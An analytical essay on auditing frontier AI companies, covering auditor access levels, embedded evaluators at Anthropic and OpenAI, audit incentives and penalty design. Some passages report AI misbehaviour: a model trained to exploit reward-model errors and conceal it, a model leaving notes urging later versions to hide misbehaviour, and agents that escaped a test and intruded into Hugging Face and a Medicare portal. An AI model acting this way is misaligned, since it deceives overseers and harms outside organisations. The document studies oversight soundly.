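Reading a company's records can also reveal that its argument is weak. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automating AI research, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, and METR thought the sample and the wording of the questions made the answers weak evidence about the overall level of risk. A careful member of the public might have made the same criticism, but couldn't have known whether the redacted passages contained better evidence. METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two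 dozen questions.

Output-only access has some advantages. The auditor tests the product that customers use, with its filters and instructions, and may not need the company's permission. Deeper access also brings a risk that someone steals the weights or leaks a trade secret. Casper and colleagues answered that companies could let auditors run their analyses on company computers without taking a copy of the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have already used an open-source tool called PySyft to run an evaluation in which neither side saw the other's secrets, but so far only on small models that aren't in commercial use.

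### A model with a planted objective

The best-known direct test of what auditors can find is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model to pursue a goal it wouldn't reveal, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them anything about the goal.

The goal was to get high ratings from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning, even where those ratings were mistaken. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these quirks and trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also exploited the quirks it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests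 that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits.

Four teams had three days each to find the objective. The three that received the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had access only to the model's outputs, failed. The successful teams' methods included provoking odd behaviour, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

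This result is weaker evidence that inside access helps than it may appear. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a 25% chance it would be the team without inside access. The teams also differed in their members and skills. And the training data contained the invented documents, which in effect described the planted fault, whereas a natural fault wouldn't normally come with a description.

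Marks and colleagues later found that the model revealed its secret when they had it write the user's side of a conversation, because they had trained only its assistant persona to hide it. This attack doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it requires more control over the conversation format than most customers have.

Researchers have since given this work to AI agents. In 2025 an Anthropic agent found the same objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a larger test, with 56 models that each hide one of 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI investigator did best with tools that needed only the models' outputs, particularly ones that used another model to generate many varied prompts. Tools for reading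 internal activity helped in some cases, but several that produced good evidence on their own didn't help the investigator because it failed to use them properly, which suggests that auditors benefit from inside access only to the extent that they can interpret what they find.

It is unclear how far these results apply to faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations, so the success rate depends on how the researchers planted the fault. Julian Minder and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training a model on one narrow subject changes its internal activity even on unrelated text, and that the change reveals the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training largely removed these traces. Planted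 faults may therefore be unusually easy to find for an auditor with access to the model's internals.

Planted faults may be harder to find in one way, because researchers often train the models to conceal them. But natural faults can involve concealment too. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during its training that advised its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Nobody knows how many similar faults OpenAI missed, so this case doesn't provide a catch rate. Tests with planted faults do, but those faults may not resemble the ones that matter.

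### Four levels of assurance

Auditors with very different access may all conclude that they "found no serious problems". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how far to trust such a conclusion. Each level adds to the access given at the previous one.

| Level | Length | Access | A conclusion it could support | What could still escape |
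|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Outputs and chain of thought from several versions of a system, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents and key staff | In three weeks of testing, no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Probabilities behind the outputs, samples of logs, records of computing power, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas that the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
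| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights of all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, decision or relevant message | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers |

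The levels differ mainly in whether the auditor allows for fraud as well as error. At the two lower levels, she can catch mistakes and carelessness, but she assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. At AAL-4, she assumes that it may be, as inspectors do when they verify an arms treaty.

At the higher levels, auditors also examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, she may find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled, while its engineers use an unreleased model with far wider permissions. Or she may test a system thoroughly, and the company may connect it to a new tool a month later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change.

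They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI now and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

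The scale is useful mainly because it makes auditors state what they have assumed. But a higher level isn't better for every question. The teams that found the planted objective had the model's weights and training data, which an AAL-2 auditor wouldn't necessarily get even after months of interviews. Three days with that access might be better for finding a hidden objective than a long audit without it.

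Some of the many people who proposed the levels work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all assess AI companies, so they have an interest in companies buying more auditing. This doesn't make their argument wrong, and hardly anyone else has the experience to write it.

### What "employee-level access" has meant so far

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had six days on site in total, and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

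In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic gave details first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams since October. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to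 colleagues working on alignment.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, so it has kept its pledge with one organisation so far.

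Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that large banks have whole teams of examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. His company works in security testing and may gain from demand for more of it, but the workload supports his point. The six have as many documents to read as an employee does, and they must also design their own tests.

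An evaluator may have broad access but be unable to publish the evidence it sees. The clearest case is METR's study of how fast Anthropic is advancing, published on November 5. The work began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent from August 12 to October 29 on it, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

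Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the evidence is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was studying. These are serious reasons to keep the evidence from the public, but weaker reasons to keep it from a second auditor, who could read all of it in confidence and say whether METR's conclusion follows.

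### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI had let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, but the new assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. It said the assessors would get some of the resources that its own researchers use, including source code, training data and discussions with engineers. What each one gets depends on its task:

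| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Unwanted behaviour that shows up inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further definition |
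| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Approved models, safety documents and researchers |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its announcement that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that is about 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 on site for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

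Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo itself if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property.

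The terms for staff interviews are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement). If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something is missing, though probably not that it concerned a monitor. They would at least see if a company refused often. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion whenever a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can.

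OpenAI also decides whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest people. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Suppose five of 500 engineers know about a problem, and OpenAI approves 20 of the 500 without knowing which five they are. The chance that the list includes at least one of the five is a little under one in five. If OpenAI knows about the problem and wants to hide it, the chance is zero. An engineer is also unlikely to volunteer bad news if OpenAI will be told of the approach before the conversation begins. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid both problems.

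Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, whose help an outsider needs to find blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, noted that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the research teams. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. METR had said outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

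OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks that may well be true, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise and appears to be retreating from it. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

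The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, especially as METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In an earlier pilot, which ran from July 21 to August 11 according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal code and documents under escort. Both agreed to publish only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. But this fear justifies limits on what assessors take away or publish more than limits on whom they talk to, because an engineer on an approved list can reveal as many trade secrets as one who isn't.

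The lack of Slack access is harder to judge. A company's internal messages contain most of its secrets, and they aren't always good evidence. Anthropic employees guessed in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because individual speedups differ from the company's overall speedup. Messages are more useful for helping an auditor decide what to ask about. Without them, Apollo has to rely on the documents OpenAI considers relevant to the four claims.

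Altman's phrase doesn't describe these terms. Apollo's pilot is comparable to or better than an AAL-2 audit in length and access to training data, but an AAL-2 audit also includes interviews across departments and records of how the company made its decisions. The result will be much more informative about particular models over a particular period than about OpenAI as a whole.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

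Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. This can weaken an audit even if every auditor is honest, because a company can look for one who happens to find nothing.

Take again the test that catches 60% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, where 10% of models are faulty. After one audit with those error rates, a model that passes has a 4.5% chance of being faulty. Now suppose that a company can hire up to three auditors whose errors are independent, keep any bad result private and publish the first good one. A faulty model then gets a pass unless all three auditors catch it:

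chance that a faulty model gets a pass = 1 − 0.6³ = 78%

Nearly every sound model also gets a published pass. Among 1,000 models, about 78 faulty and 900 sound ones get one, so the chance of a fault after a pass is 8%. The published result has lost most of its value, even though each auditor was as careful as before. A rule that companies must announce every audit before it starts would prevent this. Anthropic has announced SecureBio's review, so people would at least notice if it never appeared.

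Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fees should never depend on her findings, but they warn that she may still expect to lose future work if her report is unwelcome. In other industries, an audit firm's independence comes into question when it gets more than about 10% or 15% of its income from one client. Specialised AI auditors could hardly stay below such a limit, because there are so few leading AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend directly on the company under audit. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and they would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company she audits. Excluding every shareholder from the audit team might leave too few experts, because many experts used to work at these companies and can't easily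 sell their shares.

METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no compensation for its work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It still depends on companies for access and can't do the work if they stop inviting it. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, at least for Anthropic. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May and received much deeper access in October. But earlier in October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

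Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but if it might one day sell to OpenAI, it has a reason to stay on good terms. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason for confidence than an audit would, because Goodfire's job is to help improve the training, while an auditor would have to judge the result.

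Financial auditing faced the same problem. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board sets standards, inspects audits and can punish firms that do them badly. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar body for AI, which could read the unredacted reports. That would help with the trade-off McCandlish described, since someone other than the company and its chosen auditor would know what the redactions hid.

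### Do audit mandates produce real audits?

Making audits compulsory would stop companies from declining them, but New York City's experience shows that a mandate can achieve little. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

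The required audit is mostly a calculation. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no passing mark. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool identifies good workers, or what it responds to, so even a perfect audit under this law wouldn't answer the sort of question the hospital has about its alarm.

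Few employers have published the bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. An employer whose audit turned out badly could also reconsider whether the law covers its tool, so the published audits may look better than the typical one.

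Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that vague definitions and trouble obtaining data from employers and software vendors had hindered auditors. A vendor may hold the data an employer's auditor needs, even though the legal duty falls on the employer.

The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Complaints were few partly because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and partly because the city's helpline often misdirected calls. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools, 75% never reached the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one breach of the law. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.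 If all 17 were real and included the one the department had found, the department had caught about 6% of them.

So the law failed at several stages before the quality of an audit could matter. The city had no list of the employers the law covered and no reliable way to notice a missing audit. A mandate for the largest AI developers would avoid some of these problems because those developers are few and well known, but it would face problems of access and independence instead.

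California legislators have tried to deal with both. Assembly Bill 1405, in its 2025 version, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish the list and let people report misconduct. This wouldn't give auditors more access, but it would make it harder for a company to use one with a bad record. Early versions of Senate Bill 813 went further and would have the state approve private bodies to set standards and certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits, which gives them a reason to take part but also to seek the most lenient certifier. The scheme would therefore depend heavily on how strictly the state supervised those bodies.

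At the national level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so it relies on the companies to keep their word. If one of OpenAI's four assessors concludes that it saw too little to judge, it can say so publicly, but the accord gives nobody the power to make OpenAI show it more.

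## How should rules and penalties work when monitoring misses things?

Unlike a voluntary accord, a law can let a regulator demand evidence and fine companies that break the rules. But the regulator's auditors will miss some violations and report some that never happened, and the penalties have to allow for both errors.

Suppose that a developer can save $10 million by skipping a safeguard. The regulator audits one developer in five each year. An audit finds fault with a guilty developer half the time and with an innocent one 5% of the time. If the fine is F, a developer can expect to pay:

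- 0.2 × 0.5 × F = 0.10F if it skips the safeguard
- 0.2 × 0.05 × F = 0.01F if it doesn't

Skipping the safeguard therefore adds only 0.09F to the developer's expected fines. To outweigh the $10 million, F has to exceed about $111 million. In general, a fine deters a violation if

audit probability × (catch rate − false alarm rate) × fine > gain from the violation

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a government can make up for a low chance of punishment by making the punishment heavier. False alarms make this less attractive, because honest developers sometimes pay the heavier fine too. If every developer complies, only innocent developers pay it. With a fine of $111 million, an honest developer that has a 1% chance each year of being fined by mistake would pay an average of $1.1 million a year.

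The regulator could protect honest developers by imposing the fine only when a second, independent audit agrees with the first. The catch rate would fall to 25% and the false alarm rate to 0.25%. The fine would have to rise to about $202 million, but an honest developer's average cost would fall to about $100,000 a year.

Now suppose that the law caps fines at $15 million. Even if the regulator audits every developer every year, the fine deters the violation only if

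(catch rate − false alarm rate) × $15 million > $10 million

So the catch rate has to exceed the false alarm rate by more than about 67 percentage points. In the example the difference is 45 points, so skipping the safeguard adds only $6.75 million to the developer's expected fine, and the developer still gains by skipping it. Auditing every developer three times a year, independently, and fining it if any audit found fault would be just enough to change that. But one honest developer in seven would then pay a fine each year.

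This assumes that developers care only about average costs and that the fine is the only cost of an adverse finding. If a finding also lost the developer $100 million in business, a fine of about $11 million would be enough in the original example. For a company with a reputation to lose, publishing the finding may deter more than the fine does.

### The ceilings in force

California and the European Union have set very different maximum penalties for the developers of the largest models.

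| Law | Highest penalty | What a developer can pay it for |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or submit a required document, making certain false or misleading statements, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the rules on general-purpose models, withholding or misstating information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order from the Commission |

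At the audit and error rates in the example, a $1 million penalty deters only violations worth less than $90,000. California could collect more by proving many separate violations, but it would have to prove 111 to reach $111 million. New York's RAISE Act will allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is not much better.

Article 101 allows much larger fines for large companies. The ceiling of 3% of turnover exceeds the €15 million ceiling once turnover passes €500 million, and it reaches €111 million at a turnover of about €3.7 billion. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026, but only for intentional or negligent breaches. It also has to consider how serious each breach was, so most fines would probably be well below the ceiling.

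Article 101 also sets the same maximum fine for hiding evidence as for the violation the evidence might reveal. If the fine for hiding evidence were lower, a guilty developer would refuse to hand over its records.

### Auditing after trouble

Holmström's idea of investigating only after a bad outcome can reduce both the fine and the number of audits. Suppose that 40% of developers that skip the safeguard have a visible incident within a year, compared with 10% of those that keep it, and that the regulator audits only developers that have had an incident. A developer that skips the safeguard then has a 20% chance of a fine (0.4 × 0.5), and one that keeps it has a 0.5% chance (0.1 × 0.05). The necessary fine falls from $111 million to about $51 million. If nearly everyone complies, the number of audits also falls by half.

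This works because the incident is evidence of a missing safeguard. But it also gives the developer a strong reason to hide its incidents.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how a regulator can encourage companies to confess without making violations worthwhile. In the random audit example, the regulator could fine a developer $120 million if it is caught and $11.5 million if it confesses. A guilty developer that keeps quiet can expect to pay $12 million, so it does better to confess. But a developer that skips the safeguard and confesses has a net loss of $1.5 million, while an honest developer expects to lose only $1.2 million to false alarms. Developers therefore still do better to comply, and the regulator learns of violations that it would have missed 90% of the time.

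The method depends on a large gap between the two penalties. SB 53 allows only a small one, because the maximum penalty for concealing an incident is $1 million.

### Making developers bet on their own claims

A developer usually knows more about its system than any auditor does. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when a regulator can use that knowledge instead of trying to match it.

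In their model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence caps what the company can earn for each possible test result. The regulator, which sees only the test results, must design the menu so that every company that meets the requirement can expect a profit with at least one licence, while a company that breaks it can't expect to earn back its fee with any of them. Companies with bad products then choose not to enter.

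For example, suppose the law requires an error rate below 10% and the fee is $1 million. One licence lets a company earn $8.2 million if its system gets all 20 random test cases right, and nothing otherwise.

| True error rate | Chance of getting all 20 right | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | $2.9 million |
| 10% | 12% | $1.0 million |
| 20% | 1.2% | $0.1 million |

Only a company with an error rate below 10% can expect to profit. The licence is a bet on the company's own claim, with the same mathematics as the running bets that detect when a chatbot gets worse. Singh and colleagues note that a regulator could use penalties instead of earnings, and that the cap on penalties would then limit how much a company can stake.

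A company with a 5% error rate would still lose its $1 million 64% of the time. The model assumes that companies care only about their average profit, but a small company might not take that risk. A licence that also paid something for 19 correct answers would reduce the risk but not remove it. The model also assumes that companies know how good their systems are. A company that overrates its system will buy a licence and probably lose money, but its customers will get a bad product in the meantime, because the licence discourages bad providers without blocking them.

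Singh and colleagues prove that a menu of this kind exists if and only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. "Closed" means that borderline results count as failing, and "convex" means that any random mixture of two failing systems also fails.

A checklist can easily break that condition. Suppose that a diagnostic tool must have an error rate below 10% for men and also below 10% for women:

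| System | Errors for men | Errors for women | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 16% | No |
| B | 16% | 0% | No |
| A or B, chosen at random for each patient | 8% | 8% | Yes |

Singh and colleagues treat the mixture as a way around the rule, because the company hasn't improved either system. That is debatable, since men and women would each get an error rate of 8%. The more serious problem affects an honest company whose single system has those same error rates. If a licence pays a set amount for each kind of test result, the expected earnings from a mixture are the average of the expected earnings from its parts. Any licence that is profitable at 8% for both groups must therefore also be profitable for A or for B, so the regulator can't admit the honest company without also admitting one of the lopsided systems.

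The regulator could instead exclude all mixtures of failing systems. In this example, it would admit only companies whose two error rates add up to less than 10%. That would keep out A and B, but also the honest company. Lawmakers who write long checklists may therefore have to choose between letting some bad products in and keeping some good ones out.

The licences also have the weaknesses of the tests they rely on: models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and some failures are too rare to show up. Singh and colleagues assume that regulators can enforce rules only about what they can observe from outside, so their method can't directly reward an internal property of a model.

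No current law offers such a menu. SB 53 is slightly similar because it penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer puts money at risk when it makes promises. But a developer can reduce the amount at risk by promising less.

### Where to place the rule

Most AI products pass through more than one company, and a safety rule that binds only the last company can make the product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can happen. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and the companies agree how to share the revenue. The developer of a general-purpose model then decides how much to invest in safety. Finally, a specialist, such as a medical software vendor, adapts the model and can invest more in its safety.

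A simple version of the model fixes the revenue split at half each. Let the developer add safety x and the vendor add safety y, so that the product's safety is x + y. Each company receives revenue equal to x + y and pays the square of what it added:

- developer's profit = x + y − x²
- vendor's profit = x + y − y²

Without a rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at 0.5. The product's safety is 1.0. The other rows show what happens when the regulator sets a minimum:

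| Rule | Developer adds | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.9; only the vendor is responsible | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Product must reach 1.2; only the vendor is responsible | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must add 0.6, and the vendor must bring the product to 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

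A minimum of 0.9 lowers the product's safety, which was already above that level. The developer can stop spending on safety because it knows the vendor must now make up the difference or leave the market. The vendor stays because it still makes a small profit, but it has no reason to go beyond 0.9.

A stricter rule on the vendor alone makes the product safer but leaves the vendor with no profit. When the regulator binds both companies, the product is just as safe and both earn more than they did without any rule. Both would have gained from jointly promising to do more, but neither could trust the other to keep that promise until the law made it binding.

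Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring effect occurs widely, provided that without regulation the developer would have invested something in safety and the vendor would have made a profit. In their example, which has one developer and three specialists, a minimum safety requirement that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

These results are theoretical, and Laufer and colleagues don't show that any real law has backfired. They treat safety as a single number that companies can raise at each stage. In practice, a vendor may be unable to fix a flaw in the underlying model at any price, which would make it even more important for rules to cover the developer. However, a developer with many customers in unregulated industries might keep investing in safety for those customers.

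The most important assumption here is that the regulator can measure safety and punish every shortfall. A hospital can test the finished alarm, but determining how much of its safety came from the underlying model is much harder. A regulator whose rules cover both companies may therefore be able to enforce them only against the vendor, which is the arrangement that can backfire. Documentation from the developer is useful partly because it helps the regulator enforce the rules against the developer too.

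### Watching a product after its sale

Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance under a written plan for as long as it is in use. Much of the data will come from the organisations that use the system. The sepsis studies show why data from these organisations is needed, since the same alarm worked much better in some hospitals than in others.

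Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than:

| Incident | Deadline after the company becomes aware of it |
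|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so the postponed dates of December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 apply to them too, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. For AI that counts as a medical device, most incidents will go through the existing reporting system for such devices, and Article 73 will cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

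A reporting duty works only if someone connects the harm with the system. If a sepsis alarm fails to go off and the patient dies, her doctors may attribute the death to the infection and so never report the alarm.

Article 73 also leaves out accidents during a developer's own experiments. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is therefore unclear how many of the 2026 incidents SB 53 would cover.

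### What a count of incidents can show

The number of incident reports can easily mislead people about whether incidents are becoming more common. Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 incidents in one year and the developer detects 20% of them, so it reports 20. The next year it improves both its safeguards and its monitoring. There are only 60 incidents and it detects 60% of them, so it reports 36. Reports have risen by 80% although incidents have fallen by 40%.

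reports = incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

If a regulator charged $1 million for each reported incident, it would collect $20 million in the first year and $36 million in the second, so the developer would pay more even though it had become safer. The regulator would reward better monitoring if it set a heavier penalty for incidents that the developer didn't report and somebody else discovered.

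To interpret the count, the regulator needs an estimate of the share detected. A developer can stage harmless incidents, without telling the people who watch for them, and see how many they catch. The regulator can also compare two independent sources. Suppose that a developer's logs reveal 40 incidents, outside organisations report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The logs contain two thirds of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also contain two thirds of all incidents, the total is about 60:

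40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and seeing how many in a second catch have marks. The estimate of AI incidents will be too low if both sources tend to notice the same conspicuous ones, which seems likely.

### Two intrusions in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face and of an Australian government service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Investigators and journalists have since established enough dates to measure the delays.

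| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | July 11 to 13 | June 19 |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, which announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible | OpenAI, by August 12 |
| OpenAI noticed | July 19 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the organisation | July 20 | September 10 |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | July 21 | September 23 |

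OpenAI took eight days from the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to notice suspicious activity on its own systems, but only two more to tell Hugging Face and the public. Most of the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives the date of Hugging Face's own announcement.

In a later lawsuit, California's lawyers allege that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its first public statement, however, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own systems when the companies made contact, so on either account Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did.

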